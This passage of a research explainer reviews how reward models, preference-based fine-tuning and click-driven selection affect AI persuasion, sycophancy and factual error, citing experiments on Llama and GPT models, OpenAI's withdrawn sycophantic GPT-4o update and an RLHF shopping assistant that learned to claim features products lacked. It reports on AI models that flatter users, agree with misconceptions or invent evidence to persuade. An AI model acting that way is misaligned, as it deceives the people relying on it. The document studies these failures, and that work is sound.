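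This validation has some gaps. All 198 messages came from GPT-4o in the first experiment, so it didn't test messages from the Llama models or messages picked by the reward model. Hackenburg and colleagues also chose messages whose accuracy was spread evenly over the scale, which tends to produce a higher correlation than a random sample would. A correlation also doesn't reveal a constant error. If a checker rated every claim ten points too low, its ratings would correlate perfectly with the correct ones, but it would call too many claims inaccurate.

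Differences in error rate between groups of conversations are more trustworthy than the error rates themselves, because a constant error in the checker affects both groups in much the same way. The differences could still mislead if the checker is too harsh on obscure claims and one group contains more of them.

### What selection did to the Llama models

The clearest results come from two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-405B. Hackenburg and colleagues first gave both the same training in ordinary conversation ("chat-tuning"). They then tested selection and, separately, fine-tuning on persuasive dialogues. The table gives the average effect of each across the two models.

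| Effect on the chat-tuned Llama models | Best of 12 replies | Fine-tuning on persuasive dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | +2.32 points | +0.26 points (not significant) |
| Share of claims rated accurate | −2.22 points | +4.89 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | +1.15 | +0.42 |

Without either method, the models moved opinions by 7.3 points on average, so selection made them nearly a third more persuasive. The small model gained most, with its effect rising from 5.9 to 9.0 points, slightly above GPT-4o's 8.5 points without selection in the same experiment. Choosing among 12 candidates evidently didn't overoptimize the reward model enough to make selection useless. The experiment used only one pool size, so it doesn't show whether a smaller or larger pool would have made the models more persuasive.

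Selection also raised the error rate that participants saw. The 95% interval for the loss of accuracy is 1.3 to 3.1 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Before selection, about 23% of the larger model's claims and 29% of the smaller model's were inaccurate, so the error rate rose by roughly a tenth in relative terms.

The general formula for best-of-n gives an idea of how strongly errors were related to the reward model's score. If everything the model might write is ranked by score from 0 to 1, the best of 12 candidates lies on average at 12/13, or 0.92, and an unselected reply at 0.50. If the error rate rises linearly with rank, and this move of 0.42 raises it by 2.22 points, then it rises by only about 5 points from the lowest-scoring replies to the highest-scoring ones. Even selecting from an unlimited pool would then raise the error rate users see by just 2.6 points compared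 with unselected replies. The real relationship may not be linear, especially among the highest-scoring replies.

Selection also gave people more claims to read, even though the conversations were slightly shorter. With the larger model, for example, the average number of messages from the AI fell from 6.4 to 6.1. The accuracy figure doesn't reflect the increase in claims because the analysis calculated the share of accurate claims within each conversation and then averaged over conversations, omitting the roughly one quarter that had no checkable claims.

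If a conversation without selection contains 5 claims, close to the average in this experiment, and 25% of them are wrong, it contains 1.25 false claims. With selection, it contains 6.15 claims, of which 27.2% are wrong, or 1.67 false claims. The number of false claims rises by a third, although the error rate per claim rises by less than a tenth. About two-thirds of the increase in false claims comes from the additional claims and would have occurred even if the error rate had stayed at 25%.

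### Fine-tuning on persuasive dialogues

Fine-tuning had almost the opposite effect, making the Llama models' claims more accurate but not making the models significantly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues took conversations from the first experiment and estimated how far each participant's opinion would move, given their background and the issue. They kept the quarter of conversations in which opinions moved furthest beyond the estimate, and trained the models to imitate 9,270 of them.

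One likely reason for the better accuracy is that most of the training dialogues came from GPT-4o. In the first experiment, 85% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 74% for the larger Llama model. A model trained to imitate GPT-4o may reproduce its patterns, including the kinds of claims it makes. Selection lacked this advantage because the reward model could only choose among replies that the Llama models wrote.

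The models without fine-tuning also received one of eight persuasion strategies, including one that told them to present a lot of evidence, while the fine-tuned models received none. Some of the 4.89-point gain may therefore come from dropping those instructions rather than from fine-tuning. The estimate for selection doesn't have this problem, because the conversations with and without the reward model had the same mix of instructions.

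Conversations with models that had both fine-tuning and selection moved participants' opinions by 9.9 points for the larger model and 9.1 for the smaller, compared with 7.6 and 5.9 for models with neither. If the effects of fine-tuning and selection on accuracy add up, the claims were also about 2.7 points more accurate. Persuasion and error don't have to rise together, because fine-tuning can improve accuracy more than selection reduces it.

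### Smaller effects on frontier models

Selection increased persuasion much less for models that their developers had already trained extensively. These were GPT-3.5, two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, all since superseded. Selecting from 12 candidates changed persuasion by −0.08 points, indistinguishable from zero, and selecting from 20 added 0.80 points. The weighted average gain over both experiments was 0.63 points, on an average effect of 9.8.

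Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, leaving the reward model less variation to choose from. This fits the earlier bell-curve model, in which halving the spread of the candidates halves the expected gain, while going from 12 candidates to 20 raises it by only about 15%. But the reward model may also be worse at ranking replies from these models, and the small gain alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

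Choosing among similar replies should limit the loss of accuracy as well as the gain in persuasion, and the results are consistent with this. The share of accurate claims fell by 1.20 points with 12 candidates and 0.30 with 20, and neither change was statistically significant. In the larger test, with 20 candidates, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 0.5, so a loss as large as the Llama models' is unlikely. According to the paper's abstract, methods that increased persuasion also "systematically decreased factual accuracy". The evidence on selection supports this for the Llama models but not for the frontier models.

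In these experiments, all the candidates for a reply came from the same instructions. The paper suggests that choosing among replies written under different instructions would probably be more persuasive. This approach could also raise the error rate by considerably more, because the most persuasive instructions produced much less accurate claims.

### The number of claims as a link between appeal and error

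The eight persuasion strategies included telling stories, appealing to moral values, and listening carefully before arguing. The most effective was a prompt to rely on facts and evidence, especially new information. It was 2.29 points more persuasive than a prompt to be as persuasive as possible. The table compares this information prompt with the average of the other seven in the third experiment, combining conversations with and without selection.

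| Model | Persuasion, other prompts | Persuasion, information prompt | Claims, other → information | Inaccurate claims, other → information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.5 | 10.4 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 10% → 16% |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 | 15.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 18% → 28% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.8 | 15.4 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 22% → 38% |
| Grok-3 | 9.0 | 11.8 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 27% → 55% |

With every model, the prompt that asked for information raised persuasion, the number of claims and the share of claims that were wrong. It affected accuracy far more than selection did. Nobody tested why a model's claims become less accurate as it makes more of them. The model may run out of facts it can recall reliably and start making claims that are partly recalled or invented.

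Across the eight strategies, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion, and that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions and 75% among the frontier models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a later experiment with consistent results. Limiting how much the AI could write reduced its persuasiveness to the level of expert human persuaders. The number of checkable claims also predicted which humans persuaded best, so the pattern is not limited to language models.

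The number of claims could therefore have the same effect here as strikingness did in the first worked example. A reward model that predicts persuasion will tend to score replies with many claims higher, and those replies may also be less accurate.

The number of claims explains only part of the gain, though. At 0.30 points each, the 1.15 claims that selection added to the Llama conversations would account for about 0.35 points of persuasion, or 15% of the actual gain of 2.32. The reward model must also have selected replies that were more persuasive for other reasons, such as better arguments or a better response to the participant's last message. The comparison between models also suggests that other factors matter. Grok-3 made the most claims of the four models in the table, but with the information prompt it was clearly less persuasive than GPT-4.5 or the newer GPT-4o.

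### Whether falsehood itself persuades

Persuasive conversations could contain more errors because invented evidence is more convincing than real evidence, or merely because they include many hurried claims. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling Llama-3.1-405B, in about 1,800 conversations, that it could make up evidence whenever this would persuade better than the truth. Compared with the ordinary information prompt, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points. Persuasion fell by 0.73 points, which could easily be chance.

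This is evidence against a large benefit from lying, since the 95% interval for the change in persuasion extends no higher than +0.28 points. But it is a weak test of how false claims affect persuasion, because the model barely followed the instruction. About 27% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with about 25% under the ordinary information prompt. The experiment therefore can't establish how people would respond to a conversation full of fabrications.

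A second analysis covered all the conditions in each of the three experiments. With the total number of claims held constant, persuasion did not rise with the number of inaccurate claims in any of them. In the third experiment, each additional accurate claim was associated with a gain of 0.31 points in persuasion. The gain was 0.30 points smaller for an inaccurate claim, which left it close to zero.

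These estimates are correlational, since false claims were not randomly assigned to conversations. Models that make more errors may also argue worse in other ways. In the first experiment, which included several very small models, the estimated penalty for an inaccurate claim was an implausibly large 3.45 points, probably because those models were both inaccurate and unconvincing. Even so, the analysis is hard to reconcile with the idea that false claims drove the persuasion.

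False claims can matter more to persuasion when the position being argued is false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued either for or against it. When the models were allowed to lie, they could substantially raise or lower belief, and arguing against the theories was not consistently more effective than arguing for them. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories. The British experiments mostly concerned policies for which a model can find true evidence on either side, so using only accurate information makes it less persuasive by a smaller amount.

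The conspiracy experiments also show a risk of using people's reactions as a proxy score. Participants rated the models that promoted a conspiracy theory as more informative and collaborative than the ones that argued against it. A filter that used these ratings to choose between such replies would tend to pick the misleading ones. However, Costello and colleagues found that later corrections could reverse the change in belief.

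### False claims per conversation

The number of false claims people read depends on both the number of claims and the share that are wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated both for their most persuasive conditions in the preprint of July 2025. These conversations contained 22.1 claims on average, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% in an average conversation. Multiplying gives

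22.1 × 29.7% = 6.6 false claims, against 5.6 × 16.0% = 0.9.

The error rate per claim nearly doubled, but the number of false claims per conversation rose about sevenfold. The change in the rate alone would have produced 1.7 false claims per conversation, and the change in the number of claims alone would have produced 3.5. An audit of only the rate per claim would miss most of the increase.

The version published in *Science* has slightly higher figures for the most persuasive conditions, with 22.5 claims per conversation and 30.0% of them inaccurate, or about 6.8 false claims. Multiplying the averages gives an approximate count in either version, because conversations with more claims tend to have a larger share of wrong ones. The paper also reports that 19% of claims were inaccurate across all three experiments. With that rate instead of 16.0%, an average conversation would have about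 1.1 false claims.

The sevenfold increase does not estimate the effect of selection. To find the most persuasive conditions, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict opinion change from the language model, the prompt, the use of the reward model, and whether the conversation drew on personal information about the participant. The 500 conversations with the highest predictions moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 for all conversations. To guard against the winner's curse, they made each prediction with a version of the statistical model fitted without that conversation.

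Most of the additional errors probably come from the choice of language model and prompt. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made about 28 claims per conversation with the information prompt, and 38% of them were inaccurate. Selection changed the error rate of the frontier models by about one percentage point at most, and added about 0.3 claims per conversation in the third experiment. Changing the prompt would reduce false claims in such a system far more than switching off the reward model would.

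### Persuasion outside a survey

People who have agreed to discuss a political issue in a survey give the AI more attention than usual. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) compared these discussions with ordinary use of an AI assistant that subtly argued for or against a universal basic income when a conversation allowed it. A single open discussion in a survey moved opinions by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, about ten times as much as the hidden attempts did.

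A reward model may therefore increase persuasion much less in everyday use than in a survey. The replies would still contain as many false claims, and people would read them whether or not they changed their minds. The most persuasive replies may also be different in everyday use, since a long list of facts would look out of place in a conversation about something else. A reward model trained on such conversations might favour shorter replies with fewer claims, which could change its effect on the error rate.

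## Training a model on the outputs its audience preferred

In the political conversations, a reward model selected among replies, but the models that wrote them stayed the same. A developer can also train the model on the selected outputs. The selection then still affects what users see after the filter is switched off, because the model has become more likely to write the kind of output the filter selected.

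The simplest version is called rejection fine-tuning. The model generates several outputs for each request, the filter picks one, and the developer fine-tunes the model only on the chosen outputs. The training data doesn't include the reasons for each choice, so the model can learn anything the chosen outputs have in common, including their errors.

### How the error rate carries over

If the training works perfectly, the model produces outputs like the ones its audience preferred. The error rate across all its outputs then equals the error rate users saw before the training, and the next round of selection starts from that rate.

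Suppose that 10% of a model's outputs are wrong and that readers choose between two at a time. Their choice affects the error rate only when one output is right and the other wrong. If they pick the wrong one in 60% of those cases, the share of winners that are wrong is

0.10² + 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.60 = 11.8%.

After training, 11.8% of the model's outputs are wrong even if users see the first thing it writes. A second round raises this to 13.9%. In general, if ε is the pool error rate and w is the chance that a wrong output beats a right one,

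new pool error rate = ε + (2w − 1) ε (1 − ε).

Five rounds of retraining raise the error rate to 22.1%, and ten raise it to 42.6%. If readers instead pick the wrong output 40% of the time, five rounds lower it to 3.6%. A slight preference in either direction therefore changes the error rate much more with retraining than in a single choice. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) derive the rule for any number of candidates in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. One round with K candidates can make an output at most K times as common.

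Rounds add up even faster when the filter always picks the higher score. After one round with two candidates, each new output is like the higher-scoring of two old ones, so the higher-scoring of two new outputs is like the highest-scoring of four old ones. Ten rounds are equivalent to choosing among 1,024 outputs of the original model. With the earlier filter whose top 1% of scores was unreliable, the error rate would fall for two rounds, return to its starting level after four and reach 60% after ten. Choosing from a small pool protects against rare, high-scoring errors only if the developer doesn't keep retraining on the selected outputs. Real training is less exact, and a model probably learns the common features of the selected outputs more readily than the rare ones.

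### Sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested one round of this training on two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to be appealing and to stay faithful to the source. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members, who each chose one.

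El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained each model on the version that most of the audience preferred, together with the reasoning the model had written before it. In the second method, text feedback, they also trained the model to predict the audience's comments on both versions. Only rejection fine-tuning tests selection alone, because the comments add information that a choice between two outputs doesn't contain.

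The researchers trained on 1,024 items per task and tested on another 1,024. GPT-4o then checked the new outputs for problems, and the table shows the share it flagged.

| Problem flagged | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Invented numbers in campaign speeches | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
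| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Invented numbers in social media posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

The paper's abstract reports "188.6% more disinformation" on social media, which refers to the rise in Qwen's disinformation rate from 1.66% to 4.79% under text feedback, or about three percentage points. Under selection alone, Qwen's rate rose by 139%, or 2.3 points. Llama's rate fell by 15% under selection and 29% under text feedback, although the simulated audience preferred both trained versions to the original.

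In the sales task, the model that gained more appeal also wasn't the one whose errors rose most. Training made Llama's pitches more popular, winning 56.3% of comparisons with the untrained model, and raised the rate of flagged pitches by only 0.13 points. Qwen's pitches barely gained in popularity, winning 50.1% of comparisons, but their flagged rate rose by 0.52 points.

That last increase, from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15, could easily be chance. The paper's standard deviations don't settle this, because they come from running the detector three times and don't include random variation in the pitches a model writes. Qwen's rise on social media, from about 17 posts to 41, is much harder to explain by that kind of variation.

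The increase did not recur when El and Zou repeated the experiment with a different audience, simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Selection lowered Qwen's rate of invented numbers on social media from 2.70% to 2.38%, and Llama's from 5.86% to 4.39%. Text feedback still raised Qwen's rate, to 4.79%. Across both models and both audiences, selection alone reduced invented numbers on social media in three of four cases.

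Qwen's two starting rates, 1.66% and 2.70%, are also a reason for caution about small changes. Both are for the untrained model, which no audience had influenced, so the difference of about a point must come from chance in writing or checking the posts. The sales results are more consistent, since selection raised the flagged rate for both models with both audiences, but the average rose only from 1.70% to 1.95%.

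Even a clear increase in the error rate would not show that the audience had favoured errors. El and Zou compared the trained models with the untrained ones, but fine-tuning a model on its own writing might change its error rate regardless of which outputs the developer keeps. Training another copy on randomly chosen outputs would separate this effect from that of the audience's choices. An easier test would be to check whether the winning outputs in the training data contained more errors than the losing ones.

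### What the detector and the simulated buyers leave uncertain

For speeches and posts, the "disinformation" check tested only whether the text contained a number that was missing from the source. It caught a post that gave 80 deaths in a Quetta bombing when the article had reported at least 78. An invented quotation or motive would not count. The sales check tested whether a pitch would "directly or indirectly recommend, instruct, justify, or minimize" unfair or deceptive conduct, which is a roundabout way of looking for false claims. In one example of misrepresentation, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description never mentioned the material.

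Human annotators checked 20 outputs for each kind of problem. For social media posts, they disagreed with GPT-4o on one of ten flagged posts and one of ten unflagged ones. That sample is too small to measure how often GPT-4o missed errors, and it flagged so few posts that even a low miss rate would matter. If it missed an invented number in 2% of the posts it passed, Qwen's true starting rate would be more than double the reported 1.66%.

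The simulated buyers are a separate concern. GPT-4o-mini played them from short character descriptions, including some of film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The buyers saw only the two pitches, not the product information, so they had little chance to notice and reject an invented claim. Real customers can sometimes look things up or return a product that doesn't match the pitch.

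El and Zou tested whether people also preferred the trained model's output. They showed participants pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama model and one from the version trained with text feedback. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, very close to the 55.9% among simulated buyers. The 925 choices came from 38 people judging 49 products, so they are not fully independent, although the paper's significance test assumes they are. The result is still reasonable evidence that the simulated buyers' preferences predicted people's preferences in this task. The test didn't cover rejection fine-tuning, the other tasks or Qwen, and a model trained on real people's choices might have had a different error rate.

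### Training for immediate satisfaction

An experiment with stronger training had far larger effects. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared a Llama-3-8B shopping assistant before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which repeatedly makes highly rated outputs more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The reward was the user's immediate satisfaction. In each test, a customer wanted a certain feature, and the researchers controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest product.

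| What the assistant knew about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked it, or had an undesirable version | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The training seems to have changed what the assistant claimed more than what it could work out. Liang and colleagues found no comparable loss when they tested its knowledge with multiple-choice questions. The scenarios are a stress test, since customers hope to hear about the cheapest product with the feature they want, so the rates don't describe ordinary shopping conversations. But they show that training on satisfaction can turn an occasional false claim into the usual answer, which a single choice between two drafts could not do.

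### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI had a similar problem in a deployed product. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, tending to agree with users and please them when it shouldn't have. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

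OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

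User approval then influenced the decision to release the model. OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, judging by measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Its other tests of behaviour generally looked good too, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The user trial was badly suited to detecting it, because the trial measured approval and people tend to approve of sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

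By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

OpenAI's account is unusually frank, but it is an early assessment and includes no error rates. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI says only that each change "may have played a part". The thumbs-up signal is a plausible cause, but nobody outside the company has been able to isolate its effect. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong.

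### How often preferences favour agreement over truth

Researchers had found this weakness in preference data well before the update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though they also tended to prefer truthful answers.

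Researchers tested the preference model, a kind of reward model, that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. It scored answers to users who had stated one of 266 misconceptions. In 95% of cases, it preferred an answer that agreed with the misconception to a plain correction. This comparison favoured the agreeing answers, because they were the most convincing of 4,096 attempts and the corrections had no explanation. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the preference model usually favoured it, but it still chose the agreeing answer 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

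Best-of-n selection by this model's scores, with up to 32 candidates, nevertheless made answers less likely to follow a user's mistaken suggestion or repeat a user's error. But Claude 2 repeated users' errors more often as it was trained by reinforcement learning with the same preference model. A kind of sycophancy that falls under best-of-n may therefore rise under training. The two tests used different starting models and prompts, so they don't show that training is always worse.

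Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a condition that explains such mixed results. Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with a user's false belief and 0 otherwise, and let u be its place in the score ranking. Then

sycophancy with best-of-n − sycophancy without it = n × Cov(g, uⁿ⁻¹).

The covariance is positive if agreeing answers are over-represented near the top of the ranking and negative if under-represented. This is the general formula for best-of-n written as a difference, and a similar formula covers training.

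Shapira and colleagues tested how often the condition holds, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, they had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-n increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. The overall effect of a reward model therefore depends on the mix of questions users ask, and sycophancy could increase substantially on some questions even if the average change is near zero.

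People's preference for agreement also looks weaker in newer analyses than early findings might suggest. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked whether the user was right before counting agreement as a fault. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right.

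When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap in favor of more agreeable answers was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred less agreeable answers. Selection can favor either kind of answer, depending on who chooses and what they are asked to judge.

An LLM judge can introduce the same pressure through its written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The social harmony criteria rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B with judges that favoured one of 20 values or its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, models trained to favour a value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for models trained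 to favour the opposite and 37.9% for models trained with neutral criteria.

The difference grew steadily, from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250 and 3.0 after 1,000, as it should if a small bias in selection builds up under training. But the researchers had searched for values likely to produce such a difference, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions.

### When the rounds continue

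Developers and users can also repeat the cycle unintentionally, because people publish the AI outputs they like best and later models train on text and images collected from the web. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if people's tastes stay fixed and each model trains only on the chosen outputs, the models gradually converge on producing only the first model's highest-scoring outputs. The later models' accuracy then depends on whether those outputs were accurate.

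Adding other data in every round limits the drift. In the earlier example, where readers pick the wrong output 60% of the time, the error rate climbs towards 100%. If half of the training data always comes from a fixed collection in which 10% of texts are wrong, the error rate settles at 12.1% instead. The collection has to be reliable, because its errors also come back in every round.

People's tastes may not stay fixed, since they get used to what they see. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) study an audience whose preferences drift towards the model's typical output. Without outside data, an output that starts out common enough and close enough to people's tastes eventually replaces all the others, and many different outputs could be the one that does. With enough outside data, the process reaches the same result from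 any starting point. Their theory has no separate measure of truth, so a popular error can become permanent as easily as a popular fact.

Developers usually filter the data as well. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025) analyse a cycle in which a model's owner and the public take turns selecting outputs. They prove that no such process can simultaneously preserve variety, give both sides equal influence and make the result independent of the starting point. An owner who filters for accuracy can't assume that the filtering will outweigh the public's choices.

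Even with a reliable filter, training on the selected outputs doesn't guarantee that the next model will make fewer errors. In *Success Can Still Fail*, Ng and Dodgson (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model delete unneeded files from a computer without damaging the system, and trained it only on attempts that passed an automatic check. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model got so much worse that the process stopped between the sixth and eighth rounds for lack of successful attempts. The model reached a 92.3% success rate after ten rounds with a different training method, which gave less weight to words to which the model assigned low probability and penalised departures from the original model.

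The main problem was the training method, not the kept examples. Ng and Dodgson took data from runs with a third method, whose models succeeded only 22.2% of the time after six rounds, and retrained on the same data with the most successful method. The success rate rose to 66.8%. The worked example at the start of this section assumed that a trained model reproduces the error rate of its training data, but in this experiment the choice of training method changed the success rate by more than 40 percentage points.

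## Headlines and summaries written or picked for clicks

Ng and Dodgson had an automatic check for whether a model had deleted the right files. Publishers have nothing as reliable for headlines, so they often choose them by clicks. A click is weak evidence of accuracy, because people click before reading the article and can't yet know whether the headline matches it.

Publishers usually run an A/B test, which shows randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same article, and keep the headline with the highest click rate. Readers are the filter, and the click rate is the proxy score. This filter needs a lot of traffic to work well. If the true click rates of two headlines are 2.0% and 2.2%, a site has to show each one to about 80,000 readers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With far fewer readers, the choice is close to random, and the shown error rate stays close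 to the pool error rate.

A headline can attract more readers without being false. *Clickbait?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) cites a *New York Times* headline, "$2 Billion Worth of Free Media for Trump", which drew almost three times as many readers as "Measuring Trump's Media Dominance". The more popular headline leads with a striking figure and omits how the article uses it.

### Paying writers for clicks and shares

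In *The Attention-Information Trade-Off*, Serra-Garcia (2026) tested how writing changes when the writer needs to attract attention. She hired 149 freelancers through the online marketplace Fiverr, and they wrote 595 summaries of research articles on cancer, sleep, vaccines and climate. For each article, a writer received one or two pages of material, including the abstract and a press release, and wrote a headline and three sentences.

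Most writers earned about $20, plus a possible $5 bonus. In the information group, the bonus depended on whether a reader could answer questions about the research. In the click group, it depended on whether a reader chose to read more, and in the sharing group, it depended on whether a reader expected the summary to be among the most shared. No filter chose among the writers' drafts, so the experiment is evidence of what people write when they are paid to get attention, which may differ from what a click filter would pick from a fixed pool.

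Two coders, who didn't know which group a writer was in, split each summary into single statements and marked each one as accurate, inaccurate or absent from the writer's materials. "Inaccurate" covers wrong statements, such as one that the researcher had diagnosed children with autism, and incomplete ones, such as a mention of 650,000 children that left out the country and the years. This measures faithfulness, because the coders compared statements only with the materials.

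The table shows the average number of each kind of statement per summary and the effects on readers. Serra-Garcia also gave the task to the long-superseded GPT-3.5.

| Writer and goal | Accurate | Inaccurate | Not in the materials | Click rate | Correct answers from the summary alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, information | 4.3 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 20% | 57% |
| Freelancers, clicks | 3.7 | 0.35–0.39 | 1.46 | 25% | 5.5 points lower |
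| Freelancers, sharing | 3.5 | 0.35–0.39 | 1.71 | 24% | 6.8 points lower |
| GPT-3.5, information | 5.2 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 17% | 68% |
| GPT-3.5, clicks | 4.9 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 22% | 1.6 points lower |
| GPT-3.5, sharing | 4.6 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 21% | 4.7 points lower |

The freelancers who wrote for attention gave a smaller amount of accurate information about the research and filled the space with material of their own, but they did not make more inaccurate statements. The click group mentioned who or what the researchers had studied in 39% of summaries and the sharing group in 34%, compared with 48% for the information group. Those writing for attention also addressed the reader as "you" much more often.

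Whether the error rate rose depends on what counts as an error. Only about 6% or 7% of statements were inaccurate in any group. The audit of Google's AI Overviews also counted as errors any claims that no cited page mentioned. By that rule, the share of faulty statements rose from about 22% in the information group to 33% in the click group and 37% in the sharing group. That rule is too harsh here, because many of the added statements made no claim about the research. One said only that the reader must have heard rumours about vaccines and autism. Others were more serious, such as advice to change one's diet when the materials reported only a correlation. Unjustified implications of this kind appeared in 29% of the information group's summaries. The share was hardly different in the click group and 12 points higher in the sharing group, though the latter result was borderline.

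The freelancers knew their work was part of a study, which may have made them more careful. But outright errors were also rare in the headlines Serra-Garcia collected from news sites, blogs and Twitter about the same articles. At most 4% were inaccurate, though GPT-3.5 did the classifying.

### What readers learned

Readers answered four questions about each article, on its finding, sample, method and conclusion. With the summary in front of them, readers of the click group's summaries got 5.5 percentage points fewer answers right, and readers of the sharing group's got 6.8 points fewer. The drop was largest for questions about the sample, where correct answers fell from 51% to 38%. When readers answered from memory, the overall differences shrank to 2.8 and 2.1 points and were no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. People forget many of the details that the attention-seeking summaries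 leave out.

The extra clicks made up for part of the loss, because anyone who clicked received the full materials. In the information group, 20% of readers clicked and then got 82% of answers right, while the other 80% got 57% right. The average is

0.20 × 82% + 0.80 × 57% = 62%.

For the click group, the same calculation gives 0.25 × 83.3% + 0.75 × 51.5%, or 59.5%. The click rate would have had to rise to about 33% for the result to reach 62%. The rise in clicks for the sharing group is also less certain than the table suggests, since it appeared clearly in only one of the two click experiments.

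GPT-3.5 produced a similar pattern with smaller changes. Serra-Garcia gave it the same materials and asked for text that was informative, that would make readers want to read more (the click instruction), or that people would share. It wrote 15 summaries of each article for each instruction, 360 in all. Unlike the freelancers, it rarely added material of its own. When asked for shareable text, it mostly wrote less, and readers' knowledge fell by 4.7 points. Knowledge fell by 1.6 points with the click instruction, which could easily be chance, but readers did 10 points worse on questions about the sample with both the click and sharing instructions. Clicks rose significantly only with the click instruction.

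Inaccurate statements also rose, from 0.15 to 0.24 per summary with the sharing instruction, but the change was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The replication therefore leaves open whether asking a model to write for attention slightly increases false statements.

### True statements that mislead

A summary can mislead readers without containing a false statement. One of the articles reported that a molecule in broccoli and related vegetables reduced tumour growth by switching off a gene found in many cancers. The researchers had used mice and human cells. They said that people should not change their diets yet, because they would have to eat more than six pounds of vegetables a day to get enough of the molecule.

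Suppose a summary mentions the molecule, the tumours and the gene, but not the mice or the six pounds. Every statement matches the materials, yet a reader could reasonably conclude that eating more broccoli is proven to prevent cancer.

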